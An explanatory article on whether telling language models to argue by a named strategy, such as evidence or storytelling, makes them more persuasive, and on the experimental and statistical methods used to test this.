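# Does telling a language model which argumentative strategy to use make its arguments more persuasive, and how is this tested?

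## What a strategy instruction is and what it is compared with

A language model is a program, trained on a very large amount of text, that replies to a request, called a prompt, in ordinary language. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. For several years, researchers have had these models argue for policies, vaccines, charities and products, and then tested whether people were persuaded. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, covers experiments published between January 2022 and October 2025 and lists prompt design as one of five factors that affect how persuasive a model is. The other four are the model's size and ability, whether it sends a single message or holds a conversation, personalization, and whether people know that an AI wrote the text.

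A strategy instruction is the part of a prompt that tells a model to persuade by a named method, such as telling a story or citing evidence. It is compared with a plain prompt, which tells the model to be persuasive but lets it choose the method. Researchers call the result of a plain prompt unconstrained generation. Adding a strategy instruction takes almost no effort, so anyone who wants to persuade people has a reason to ask whether it helps. Whether the model follows the instruction is a separate question from whether its argument becomes more persuasive, because a model can tell a story as instructed and still persuade nobody.

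### One claim argued three ways

Take the claim that a city should make its buses free. The three passages below are invented for illustration, including every figure and person in them. Under a plain prompt, a model might write:

> Free buses would save money for the people who need it most. They would take cars off crowded roads and clean up the air. Every trip would be quicker because drivers wouldn't spend time on fares. Free buses would also make the city fairer by letting everyone get around.

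With an instruction to rely on evidence, the same model might write:

> When one city of 200,000 people dropped its fares, ridership rose 31 percent in a year and the average stop became nine seconds shorter. Fares had covered only 14 percent of running costs, and collecting them used up a fifth of that money.

And with an instruction to tell a story:

> Dana cleans offices across the river. Last winter she walked fifty minutes home along the ring road twice a week, because a second fare cost as much as her son's lunch. The buses became free in March, and now she gets home before he falls asleep.

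The instructions changed the content here as well as the tone. The second passage contains claims that a reader could look up, and the third contains almost none. The plain version uses a little of several methods. Another model might have filled its plain version with statistics unprompted, in which case the evidence instruction would have changed much less.

### The strategies

The oldest terms for argumentative strategies come from Aristotle, who divided the means of persuasion into logos, ethos and pathos. *Argumentation Synthesis following Rhetorical Strategies* (Wachsmuth, Stede and colleagues, 2018) defines logos as giving logically reasoned arguments, ethos as showing good character and credibility, and pathos as evoking the right emotions in the audience. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), a study of language models arguing in character, lists empathy, anger and guilt as typical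 emotions that pathos appeals to.

Raters need more detailed rules to decide which appeal a sentence makes. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025) includes a codebook for raters, who score each appeal from 0 to 2. Under its rules, quoting an expert counts as ethos, relying on widely accepted facts counts as logos, and warning of a bleak future counts as pathos. A sentence such as "doctors warn that thousands will die" could score on all three.

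Most recent experiments use more specific methods. The fullest published set of prompts comes from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, who compared eight prompts in political conversations with British adults. Six of the eight name a strategy:

- *Evidence*, which they call information: the model leads with facts and research findings that are probably new to the person, cites studies and experts, and builds a logical case instead of an emotional one.
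- *Storytelling*: the model opens with a short personal story about somebody, gives emotional detail, and connects the story to the wider issue.
- *Social norms*: the model shows that other people, especially people in the same community, already hold the view or are moving towards it.
- *Moral reframing*: the model finds out which values the person holds, such as fairness or loyalty, and presents the position as serving those values. Somebody who prizes thrift would hear that free buses save the cost of collecting fares.
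- *Deep canvassing*: the model asks open questions, reflects the answers back, and offers arguments only once it has the person's view.
- *Debate*: the model piles up reasons of many kinds, from cost and benefit to national greatness, and rebuts objections like a professional advocate.

These names describe the prompts only loosely. The evidence prompt combines logos with appeals to others' authority, which the debate codebook classes as ethos. The storytelling prompt also tells the model to include relevant facts. Deep canvassing began as a method for human volunteers, and People's Action Institute's *Deep Canvass Institute 2021-2023 Impact Report* describes it as listening without judgment and sharing heartfelt stories. The prompt version keeps the listening but makes anecdotes only one option among several, alongside facts and context. A result for "storytelling" or "deep canvassing" therefore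 applies to one particular paragraph of directions, and another team's paragraph under the same name might be more or less persuasive.

The format also affects which strategies a model can use and how. In a conversation, the model can ask about someone's values, but in a single written message it has to guess them or get them from the researcher. Deep canvassing, as usually understood, isn't possible in a single message.

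### Choosing a strategy before large language models

Before general-purpose language models could write an essay on request, researchers were already trying to produce arguments that followed a chosen strategy. Wachsmuth and colleagues divided the task into selecting, arranging and phrasing content, then had 26 people, mostly computational linguists and professional writers, do it by hand. For each of ten topics, the participants received a pool of 20 ready-made statements. Following either a logical or an emotional strategy, they picked one thesis, one opposing point and three supporting points, put them in order and added linking words.

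The strategy mainly affected which material writers selected. On the death penalty, one text in the logical style cited homicides in the United States and court errors, while one in the emotional style focused on a criminal's capacity for remorse. Wachsmuth and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of writers with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. It was 0.16 between writers who both used logic, 0.11 between writers who both used emotion, and 0.04 between writers using different strategies. All three values are low, as expected when a pool allows many reasonable arguments. Order and linking words hardly differed between the strategies. The study did not test whether the texts persuaded readers.

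A year later El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues (2019), in *Computational Argumentation Synthesis as a Language Modeling Task*, automated the procedure. Their model built arguments out of whole statements, as an ordinary language model builds sentences out of words. It chose types of statement to suit a logical or emotional strategy, arranged them, and then selected a statement of each type from the pool. They concluded that the model could imitate the human writers to some extent.

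In both projects the strategy controlled the choice among finished statements, so the researchers could see exactly what it had changed. Somebody who tells a current model to "use a story" can't see this directly and has to check the output. Some newer systems bring back an explicit planning step. *ARGUS* (2026) plans a mix of logos, ethos and pathos before writing. For posts from Change My View, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion, the planned mix was 44 percent logos, and arguments heavy in pathos tended to do worse. The mix made little difference on two collections of short debate propositions, which suggests that a mix that works for one audience and format won't necessarily work for another.

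### Personas, personalization and post-training

Three other ways of changing a model's arguments are easy to mistake for a strategy instruction.

A persona is an instruction to write as a particular kind of person. In *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write messages using the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans, and showed them to 4,955 Americans. When the persona matched the reader's own party, the messages differed from those written without a persona by a little over one point on a 100-point scale, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The test may have been weak, because readers correctly identified the persona's party only 46 percent of the time.

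Prompts often combine a persona with a strategy. Each strategy prompt in *Levers* gives the model the role of a canvasser who specializes in the method, while the plain prompt gives it no role. A difference in their results could in principle come from the role. The partisan experiment makes that a little less likely, though a partisan is a different role from a canvasser.

Personalization gives the model information about the person it is addressing. In the later *Levers* experiments, this was the person's age, gender, education, party, ideology, trust in AI, and starting opinion with the reasons for it. Hackenburg and colleagues gave the model this information in a random half of the persuasive conversations, assigned separately from the strategy, so they could estimate the effect of each. Moral reframing resembles personalization because it also fits the argument to the listener. But in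 moral reframing the model is instructed how to use the listener's values, while personalization supplies facts without necessarily including instructions on how to argue from them.

Post-training is training applied after a model's initial training on text to shape its behavior. One form in *Levers* trained models to imitate conversations that had already proved persuasive. Another used a second model to score at least twelve candidate replies at each turn and send the person the one it predicted would be most persuasive. Both forms require data and computing power, while a strategy instruction takes only a paragraph of text. Developers also post-train models for general use before any persuasion experiment, and that training helps determine how a model argues under a plain prompt.

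### What researchers compare the text with

"Storytelling works" can mean several things, depending on what the researchers set beside the story.

| Comparison | What the difference shows |
|---|---|
| No message | Whether receiving the argument changes anything at all |
| A neutral text or conversation | Whether the persuasive content matters, beyond the experience of reading or chatting |
| A human-written argument | Whether the model does as well as a person |
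| A plain prompt | Whether naming the strategy adds to what the model does anyway |
| A menu prompt | Whether holding the model to one method beats letting it choose among several |
| Another strategy instruction | Which of the two methods works better |

Only a comparison with the plain prompt shows whether naming a strategy makes an argument more persuasive. In an invented example, average agreement with the free-bus claim is 50 out of 100 among people who saw no argument, 58 among those who read the plain version and 59 among those who read the story. The story raised agreement by nine points over no argument, but the instruction to tell a story contributed only one of them. If the story group had averaged 55, the story would still have raised agreement by five points over no argument, but the instruction would have lowered it by three points compared with the plain version.

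The first two comparisons use a control group, meaning participants who receive no persuasive message on the issue. In chatbot studies, a neutral conversation is a stricter control than no conversation, because talking to an AI for several minutes might itself affect people's answers. Control participants in *Levers* chatted about topics such as dogs, office work and iPhones.

*Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (Anthropic, 2024) tested written arguments under four prompts. As an unusual control, it also showed people arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change of opinion. This rules out much careless answering. It is weaker evidence that people weren't shifting their answers to please the researcher, a risk Anthropic itself raises, because someone who would do that on a question about the ethics of space exploration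 may well refuse to on the freezing point of water.

Human writers are a natural comparison for a model's ability, but their expertise varies widely. Anthropic recruited ordinary participants, asked them for about 250 words, let them choose the style and promised a bonus to the most persuasive author. The partisan role-play experiment used political consultants. Neither comparison isolates the effect of a strategy instruction, because a model can outperform human writers with or without one.

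A menu prompt describes several strategies and lets the model use any or none of them. The version in *Levers* encourages the model to use them, with instructions to choose the strongest, combine them, and switch between them as the conversation goes on. Comparing a menu prompt with a plain prompt shows whether describing the strategies helps when the model is free to choose which to use, if any.

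In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tried to get British adults to sign real petitions. Their second experiment compared seven single strategies and a menu prompt with neutral conversation. It ranks the strategies, but it can't show how much of the effect came from naming a method, because it had no group in which the model tried to get the signature without being assigned a strategy.

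The plain prompt still constrains the model, despite the label "unconstrained". In *Levers*, the model was told which side to argue and not to reveal that it was trying to persuade, and single messages had to be about 200 words long. The only instruction specific to the plain condition was to "be as persuasive as you can". The closest equivalent in Anthropic's study also described a reader who was undecided, sceptical or opposed. Other baselines give much more direction. Stafford, in *Language models are persuasive*, points out that in an election experiment by Lin and colleagues, the prompt to be persuasive came with detailed directions for a respectful, argument-based case. The models followed them, relying on politeness and evidence. An instruction to use evidence would add little to such a baseline, so two studies can disagree about whether strategy instructions help simply because their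 plain prompts differ.

### What counts as persuasion

Most experiments measure attitude change, which is how much a message shifts a person's stated agreement with a claim. In *Levers*, participants rated three statements about a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The effect is the difference in average final rating between people who talked with a persuasive model and the control group, adjusted for initial ratings. Researchers report it in percentage points (pp), each equal to one step on the scale. Anthropic used a scale from 1 to 7 and subtracted the initial rating from the final one.

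Data on behaviour are harder to collect. In the petition experiments, participants counted as having signed only if they entered their name and email address and completed the form. A persuasive conversation raised the share of participants who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

Hackenburg and colleagues found little relationship between a conversation's effect on support for a petition and its effect on signing it. Across the eight prompts in their second experiment, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.18. Eight data points are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the correlation was also low, at 0.05, across the fifteen combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment. Giving people information about the issue had the largest effect on their attitudes and the smallest on signing, which it still increased by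 16.2 points.

Perceived persuasiveness is how convincing a reader says a message is. Measuring it is popular because it takes only one question and no control group. Noels and colleagues call these ratings a proxy for persuasion. They describe a study in which El Baff and colleagues had language models rewrite weak arguments to suit liberal or conservative readers, who rated the rewrites as more effective than the originals. Readers can rate an argument highly because they already agreed with it, or admire it without changing their opinion, so a rise in these ratings doesn't establish that a strategy changed anyone's mind.

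## How an experiment isolates the effect of the instruction

To test whether an instruction to use moral reframing makes a chatbot more persuasive, a researcher can have a computer randomly assign each participant to a version with that instruction in its prompt or a version without it. If participants chose for themselves, those who chose one version might be easier to persuade than those who chose the other. With enough participants, random assignment gives the groups nearly the same mix of ages, party loyalties and stubbornness, so a large difference in their final opinions almost certainly comes from the prompt.

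A typical experiment runs in this order:

1. Participants take any screening test. In *Levers*, Hackenburg and colleagues turned away people who failed a writing test at this stage, before the prompt could influence who passed.
2. Participants rate their agreement with a claim.
3. The computer assigns each person to the control group, the plain prompt or one of the strategy prompts.
4. The person reads the message or talks with the chatbot.
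5. The person rates the claim again.

The analysis keeps people in their assigned groups even if the model did not follow its instruction. It therefore measures the effect of giving the instruction, and researchers need a separate compliance check to establish whether the model followed it.

One experiment can randomize several things at once. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports a survey experiment with 6,157 people, in which the computer randomly assigned chatbot users to one of four models and to either a plain prompt or one that emphasized information. Each conversation provides data for comparing both the models and the prompts.

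### Two differences that are easy to confuse

The analysis usually takes account of where people started. A common way to do this is a regression, which predicts each final rating from the initial rating and the assigned group:

$$Y_{\text{after}} = a + b\,Y_{\text{before}} + (\text{effect of the group}) + \text{error}$$

Write $\bar{Y}_s$, $\bar{Y}_p$ and $\bar{Y}_c$ for the adjusted average final ratings under the strategy prompt, under the plain prompt and in the control group. Researchers then report one or both of these quantities:

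$$\text{strategy minus control} = \bar{Y}_s - \bar{Y}_c$$

$$\text{strategy minus plain prompt} = \bar{Y}_s - \bar{Y}_p$$

Subtracting the control group's average from the strategy group's gives the persuasive effect of the whole message, while subtracting the plain-prompt group's average instead gives the part that the strategy instruction added. In the invented example below, $b$ is 0.8, and the last column shows what each group's final average would have been if all three had started at 50.

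| Group | Before | After | After, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 50.0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| Plain prompt | 50.0 | 58.5 | 58.5 |
| Moral reframing | 51.0 | 57.5 | 56.7 |

Moral reframing scores 6.2 points above the control group but 1.8 points below the plain prompt, the same pattern as the weaker story in the free-bus example.

The evidence prompt, the most effective in *Levers*, raised agreement by 10.60 points over the control group. The plain prompt, which named no strategy, raised it by 8.34 points. The instruction therefore added about 2.3 points, and nearly four fifths of the evidence prompt's effect would have occurred without it.

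Research on human-written messages also measures both the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of a message and the difference between a message and a control group. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, pooled experiments that compared two versions. They left out a well-known review of narratives because its studies compared a story with no message or an irrelevant one, which measures only the difference from a control group.

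### How many people it takes

Small differences need large samples. For two groups of equal size, the number of participants needed in each is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{15.7 \times SD^2}{\text{difference}^2}$$

SD is the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around their group's average. The constant 15.7 comes from $2 \times (1.96 + 0.84)^2$, where both numbers reflect conventional choices. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent risk of declaring a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance, called 80 percent power, of detecting a difference that exists.

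With an assumed SD of 20 points, the formula gives these sample sizes:

| True difference | Participants per group |
|---|---|
| 8.3 points (about the plain prompt's lead over control in *Levers*) | 90 |
| 2.3 points (about the evidence prompt's lead over plain) | 1,190 |
| 1 point | 6,280 |

An experiment can be big enough to show that a chatbot persuades people but far too small to show whether naming a strategy helped. With 300 people per group, it would have at least an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between strategies only if the true difference were 4.6 points or more. If such a study finds "no significant difference" between storytelling and the plain prompt, storytelling might still be two points better or two points worse.

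Adjusting for initial ratings greatly reduces the number of participants the experiment needs, because it removes differences between people that existed before they read anything. For example, if final ratings have an SD of 33 and a correlation of 0.8 with initial ratings, the adjustment lowers the SD to about 20. Without the adjustment, the experiment would need 2.8 times as many people.

### One text is only one example of a strategy

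The sample-size formula treats the texts as fixed. A researcher who writes one story and one plain message, and shows each to a thousand people, learns only which of those two texts is more persuasive. If the story wins, that could be because it is a story, because it is a particularly good one, or because it happens to mention hospitals, and adding more readers won't show which.

If a strategy has $m$ messages and $n$ readers in total, the uncertainty in its average effect has two parts:

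$$\text{variance of the average} = \frac{SD_{\text{messages}}^2}{m} + \frac{SD_{\text{people}}^2}{n}$$

Suppose messages that use the same strategy differ in their true effects with a standard deviation of 3 points. With one message and 1,190 readers per strategy, the standard error of the difference between two strategies is 4.3 points, nearly twice a true difference of 2.3. Raising the number of readers per strategy to 100,000 lowers the standard error only to 4.2. Using 30 messages per strategy with the original 1,190 readers lowers it to 1.1.

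The best model for such a design comes from research on human rhetoric. In *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric*, Blumenau and Lauderdale (2021) compared 14 kinds of argument, including appeals to authority, fairness, history and national greatness. For each kind, they wrote one argument on each side of 12 British policy issues, such as a sugar tax and a third runway at Heathrow. That made 336 arguments, many adapted from speeches in Parliament. They used strict rules to keep the categories apart. For example, a "crisis" argument had to contain the word "crisis". They also considered personal stories, but found them too difficult to write for every issue.

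In June 2019, 3,317 members of a YouGov panel each saw pairs of arguments on four issues and said which of the two was more persuasive, or that they were about the same. This gave 13,268 comparisons, an average of 79 for each argument. Seventy-nine is too few to measure one argument well. Blumenau and Lauderdale therefore fitted a multilevel model, which estimates all the arguments together and treats each as one draw from its category:

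$$\alpha_j = \delta + \mu_e + \nu_j$$

Here $\alpha_j$ is the strength of argument $j$, $\delta$ represents how popular its side of the issue is, $\mu_e$ is the average strength of its kind of argument, and $\nu_j$ is how far argument $j$ departs from that average.

The 14 kinds of argument differed only modestly in average persuasiveness. Personal attacks and metaphors were clearly the weakest. Appeals to authority had the highest average, but the probability that they really are the strongest was just 0.53. Arguments of the same kind differed from one another much more than the averages did. Comparisons with other countries produced some of the most persuasive arguments in the study, including one for nationalising the railways, and some of the least persuasive, including one for closing large shops on Boxing Day. Testing country comparisons on only one of those issues would have led to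 a confident but misleading conclusion.

With many texts, researchers can also check rival explanations. Blumenau and Lauderdale measured seven other features of each argument, such as its length, readability and emotional tone. Longer arguments were rated somewhat more persuasive, but no other feature clearly mattered, and controlling for all seven barely changed the ranking. The same check would be useful with a language model, because an instruction to cite evidence may also make its messages longer.

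Like the second petition experiment, the study can only rank strategies, because it has no equivalent of the plain prompt. Each argument also used only one rhetorical element, whereas a real speech or chatbot reply usually mixes several.

O'Keefe and Hoeken found similar variation in a much larger body of evidence. They reanalysed 30 meta-analyses, each of which pooled experiments on one choice in writing a message, covering 1,149 studies and 280,591 participants in total. The average effect in a typical meta-analysis was small, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.10. They also calculated prediction intervals, which give a plausible range for the effect in the next study, whereas confidence intervals give one for the average effect. In 28 of the 30 cases the prediction interval included both positive and negative values, so the choice that is better on average could easily be worse in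 the next study.

| Choice in writing the message | Average effect (r) | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story rather than no story | 0.067 | 0.028 to 0.105 | −0.107 to 0.237 |
| Statistics rather than a narrative as evidence | 0.044 | −0.051 to 0.139 | −0.307 to 0.385 |
| More evidence rather than less | 0.225 | 0.182 to 0.268 | 0.040 to 0.395 |

Stories make messages more persuasive on average, but a new story may not help. The amount of evidence is one of two exceptions whose prediction interval is entirely above zero. These figures come from human-written messages, so they estimate the effect of a strategy that is actually present in the text. A language model instructed to use a strategy might not produce as sharp a contrast.

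A chatbot solves part of the sampling problem because it writes new replies for every participant, so a thousand storytelling conversations contain roughly a thousand stories. *Levers* also spread its conversations over 707 issue positions. Hackenburg and colleagues took the first ten from opinion polls, choosing positions with moderate support so that opinions could move in either direction. For the rest, they drew on polling topics and had GPT-4o generate positions balanced between left and right, then removed the unclear or irrelevant ones by hand. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* covers only two issues. The estimated effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 0.167 (standard error 0.014) on the minimum wage and 0.193 (standard error 0.121) on immigration. The immigration estimate is so imprecise that it is compatible with no effect.

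Hackenburg and colleagues note that language models can be sensitive to minor changes in a prompt, yet their study used only one paragraph of directions for each strategy. More conversations with the same prompt don't make up for that. To support a claim about storytelling in general, a study needs several independently written storytelling prompts, assigned at random, and several versions of the plain prompt to compare them with.

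### Picking a winner from many strategies

Testing many strategies makes false alarms more likely. Suppose a researcher compares seven strategy prompts with a plain prompt, each at the 5 percent significance level. If all eight prompts were equally persuasive and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 30 percent. In practice the chance is somewhat lower, because all seven comparisons share the same plain-prompt group.

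The Holm method, a common correction, sorts the results by p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the true difference were zero. With seven tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 divided by 7, the next below 0.05 divided by 6, and so on until one misses its threshold. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) used this method in a study of 24 people who argued with a chatbot that sometimes received their heart rate and pupil size. Before participants knew about the sensing, they rated the chatbot 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale when it had those signals, and the difference was still statistically significant after the correction. The evidence prompt's lead in *Levers* has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.84 to 2.75 points, far enough from zero that the lead would remain significant under any reasonable correction.

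Corrections of this kind don't adjust the estimated lead of the top strategy. That lead is probably partly luck, because luck helped decide which strategy came first. Suppose again that seven strategies have no advantage over the plain prompt, with 300 people in each group and an SD of 20. The highest-scoring of the seven will still beat the plain prompt by 1.6 points on average. With 1,190 people per group, this false lead shrinks to 0.8 points, which is still a third of the evidence prompt's lead.

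The remedy is to choose the winner with one set of participants and measure its effect with another. Cross-fitting does this within a single dataset: the researcher picks the winner in one part of the data, estimates its effect in the rest, then swaps the parts and averages the results. Hackenburg and colleagues used this approach to find the most persuasive combination of model, prompt, personalization and post-training, and estimated its effect at 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. A multilevel model also gives some protection by pulling extreme estimates towards the average.

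### People who leave before the end

Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but they may not stay comparable if the prompt affects who quits before giving a final rating. For example, suppose average agreement is 50 before a deep canvassing conversation, and 4 percent of participants, whose own average is only 20, get tired of the questions and leave. The initial average among the rest is 51.25, so the group's average rises even if the chatbot persuades no one.

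Adjusting for the initial rating removes most of this error, but it can't correct for the possibility that people who dropped out would have changed their views less than similar people who stayed. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of participants dropped out after assignment in the various parts of *Levers*, and there was some evidence that the dropout rate depended on the condition. The main results held when Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses with each missing final rating replaced by the person's initial one, which treats everyone who left as unpersuaded.

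Too few people dropped out to plausibly explain the evidence prompt's lead. If 3.5 percent of the evidence group left and nobody left the other group, those who left would have to have moved 66 points less than those who stayed to cancel a lead of 2.3 points. In a study that loses a fifth of its participants, a much smaller difference could cancel the same lead.

### Ratings of persuasiveness and changes of mind

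*I understand your perspective* (2026), which examines language models through a theory of communication, observes that much of the research on these models measures perceived persuasiveness. Some studies even use an AI judge for the rating.

The usual defence of ratings is that they go along with attitudes. *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, a meta-analysis, found an average correlation of 0.41 across 40 results, after correction for measurement error. But a correlation across people doesn't show that ratings pick out the better message. In this invented example, three people read a story and three others read statistics:

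| | Ratings of persuasiveness | Attitude change | Average rating | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story | 4, 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3 | 5 | 2 |
| Statistics | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | 4 | 3 |

Across the six people, the correlation between rating and attitude change is 0.45, slightly higher than in the meta-analysis. Yet the statistics change more minds than the story despite getting lower ratings, so anyone choosing between the two strategies by their ratings would choose the less persuasive one.

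In 2018, O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and actual effects. The higher-rated message was more effective in 58 percent of pairs, which was not significantly better than chance.

Blumenau and Lauderdale got a more encouraging result. Eight months after their first experiment, they showed 6,600 new people short paragraphs made from the highest-rated and lowest-rated arguments, and asked whether they were for or against each policy. Some people saw the strongest arguments in favour alongside the weakest against, and others saw the reverse. Support was higher in the first group on all 12 issues, by 19 percentage points for the sugar tax and by more than 10 points on five others. The difference in support tended to be larger on issues where the arguments' ratings were further apart.

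The two findings can be reconciled. Blumenau and Lauderdale compared the very best arguments with the very worst, a difference that ratings based on thousands of comparisons can detect. A strategy prompt and a plain prompt given to the same model will usually produce texts much closer in quality, so a rating is less likely to identify the better one.

Ratings of persuasiveness can also change for reasons unrelated to persuasion. In the sensing study, Wei and colleagues told participants halfway through that the chatbot could read their signals. Participants rated it as less persuasive afterwards, but there was no detectable change in how far they moved towards its position. Fatigue might explain the lower ratings, because the announcement always came at the midpoint. The sample of 24 people was also too small to rule out a modest change in attitudes.

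Attitudes are also a stand-in for behaviour, though probably a better one for comparing messages. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes*, which draws on 317 studies of 22 choices in message writing, found that the relative effectiveness of messages was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. In the petition experiments, however, effects on support and on signing were barely related, which is a reason not to rely on this finding too heavily.

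### The same word for different outcomes

Studies that report "persuasion" often measure different things. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled 12 estimates from seven studies with 17,422 participants, all comparing language models with human persuaders. Even this small, strictly selected group used six outcomes:

| Outcome | Estimates | Scale |
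|---|---|---|
| Attitude change | 4 | 5 points |
| Policy support | 3 | 5 points in one, 101 points in two |
| Perceived effectiveness | 2 | 5 points |
| Intention to act | 1 | 5 points |
| Agreement with a claim | 1 | 5 points |
| Compliance in a quiz | 1 | Yes or no |

To combine the results, Hölbling and colleagues converted each one to Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two groups by the standard deviation. The pooled difference between language models and humans was 0.02, with a confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. About 76 percent of the variation between estimates was beyond what chance would produce. The type of language model, the format and the subject together accounted for most of that variation, but Hölbling and colleagues warn that with only 12 estimates this could be overfitting, in which a statistical model matches the quirks of its data.

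Dividing by the standard deviation puts the results in common units but doesn't make them measure the same thing. The effect size also depends on which standard deviation the researcher uses. A 2.3-point advantage is a g of 0.07 if the researcher divides by 33, the SD of the raw ratings in the earlier example, and 0.12 if the researcher divides by 20, the SD left after adjustment.

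## How far an instruction changes the way a model argues

A strategy instruction can affect readers only by changing the text the model writes. If the model doesn't follow the instruction, or would have used that strategy anyway, both groups in the experiment read similar arguments. Researchers can check for this before recruiting participants by comparing texts written with and without the instruction.

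### How models argue unasked

Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026), in *Spontaneous Persuasion*, looked for persuasive techniques in conversations where nobody had asked for persuasion. They took 40 posts from Reddit forums on general knowledge, mental health, marketing and politics, and turned each into a one-sentence question. One language model played the person asking, in one of 15 styles such as arguing, venting or requesting facts, and another, such as GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, answered. They used five answering models and ran each conversation both with and without an instruction to be persuasive, for a total of 6,000 conversations. A language model acting as a judge labelled each reply with up to three techniques from a list of 40.

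Without the instruction, all but three of 7,657 replies contained at least one technique. Logical appeals appeared in 68.9 percent of replies, compared with 22.6 percent of popular human comments on the same posts. But the label is broad, and one example of a logical appeal given to the judge was a step-by-step explanation of how nicotine patches work. A model that explains things will therefore score highly even when few readers would say it was trying to persuade them.

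The instruction to be persuasive named no technique, but it changed the mix:

| Technique | Without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 68.9% | 77.4% |
| Framing (presenting something in a chosen light) | 34.3% | 52.7% |
| Reflective thinking (getting the person to think it through) | 21.3% | 3.7% |

With the instruction, the models made more logical appeals, which were already their most common strategy, and mostly stopped inviting the other person to reflect. Some of this increase may come from the rest of the prompt, which also told the model to act as an expert in simplifying complex information and to be clear and coherent.

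The strategies a model uses by default also vary with the subject and the model. Encouragement appeared in 53.1 percent of replies about mental health but 19.6 percent overall. Claude Sonnet 4 used logical appeals 9.2 points more often than the average model, while Qwen3 used positive emotion 11.1 points more often. An instruction to argue logically would probably change Claude's replies less than Qwen's.

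### What happens when models are asked for variety

A model can use the same technique in very different arguments, so counting techniques misses part of how it argues by default. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared the arguments themselves. They collected 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in *Boston Review*, then had five models write 23,381 essays on the same questions.

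In the *Times* debates, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, meaning that nobody else in the debate made substantially the same one. When Kim and colleagues gave models only the question and compared one typical argument from each, 3.4 percent were unique. For example, when asked whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models produced an argument for keeping up basic hygiene but giving up the pursuit of total sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued for this.

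Under a second prompt, each model had to write a set of essays that varied as widely as possible in their claims, support and structure. The share of unique main arguments rose to 45 percent for GPT and 82 percent for Gemini, with the other three models in between. But each model still covered only 50 to 55 percent of the arguments in the human essays, and many of the arguments it added matched none of them. The human essays may be unusually varied, because the newspaper invited the writers and its editors presumably wanted disagreement.

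Structure changed much less than content. Even in the varied essays, 89.7 percent of paragraphs argued a point directly, compared with 71.5 percent in the human essays, where more paragraphs explained, narrated or described. Supplying a particular writer's main argument, biography and tone made little difference, with 89.1 percent of paragraphs still arguing directly. The models also tended to support their claims with general statements about research findings, while people cited particular cases such as Hurricane Sandy. A general request for variety therefore seems a poor way to get a model to tell a story. None of these prompts explicitly asked for a story, so the results don't show how well a storytelling instruction would work.

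### Checking whether the model complied

Compliance is easy to check when a model refuses. In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) asked several models for propaganda, and GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused. When a model does write something, researchers have three main ways to check whether it followed the instruction.

The most direct way to test whether a model followed an instruction is to have people judge its arguments. Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, had GPT-4o rewrite emotional arguments to be calmer and calm ones to be more emotional. Five readers judged which of two arguments stirred stronger emotions in them, and in all five collections of arguments the emotion had changed as intended. Other raters compared 50 originals with their rewrites and gave them an average of 4.5 out of 5 for similarity of content.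 But when an automatic classifier didn't detect the intended change, GPT-4o tried again, up to a total of five attempts per rewrite. A chatbot that replies once, without such a filter, would probably follow the instruction less often.

Trained classifiers are cheaper for large numbers of texts. Jose and colleagues trained six, one for each propaganda technique, on news articles in which people had marked the techniques. Their average F1 score was 0.82, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of flagged sentences that contain the technique with the share of real cases that the classifier finds.

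An AI judge can identify strategies using only a written definition of each one. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.1 checked each text for logos, pathos and ethos separately. GPT-5.1 was not one of the models studied, which reduces the risk of a judge favouring text like its own.

All three methods depend on how well human raters agree with one another, and on how well the machine agrees with them. Raw percentages can mislead when nearly every text contains the strategy. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

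$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{agreement expected by chance}}{1 - \text{agreement expected by chance}}$$

Suppose two raters each find a story in 90 of 100 texts, and they agree on 90 of the 100. They would agree on 82 by chance alone, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44.

Agreement in these studies depended heavily on what the raters had to decide:

| Study | Task | Who is compared | Kappa |
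|---|---|---|---|
| Poungpeth and colleagues | Find any of 40 techniques | Two people | 0.60 averaged over techniques, 0.85 pooled |
| Kim and colleagues | Rate the overlap between two arguments | Two people | 0.61 with four grades, 0.80 with two |
| Jose and colleagues | Count uses of loaded language | Classifier and each of three people | 0.70 to 0.75 |
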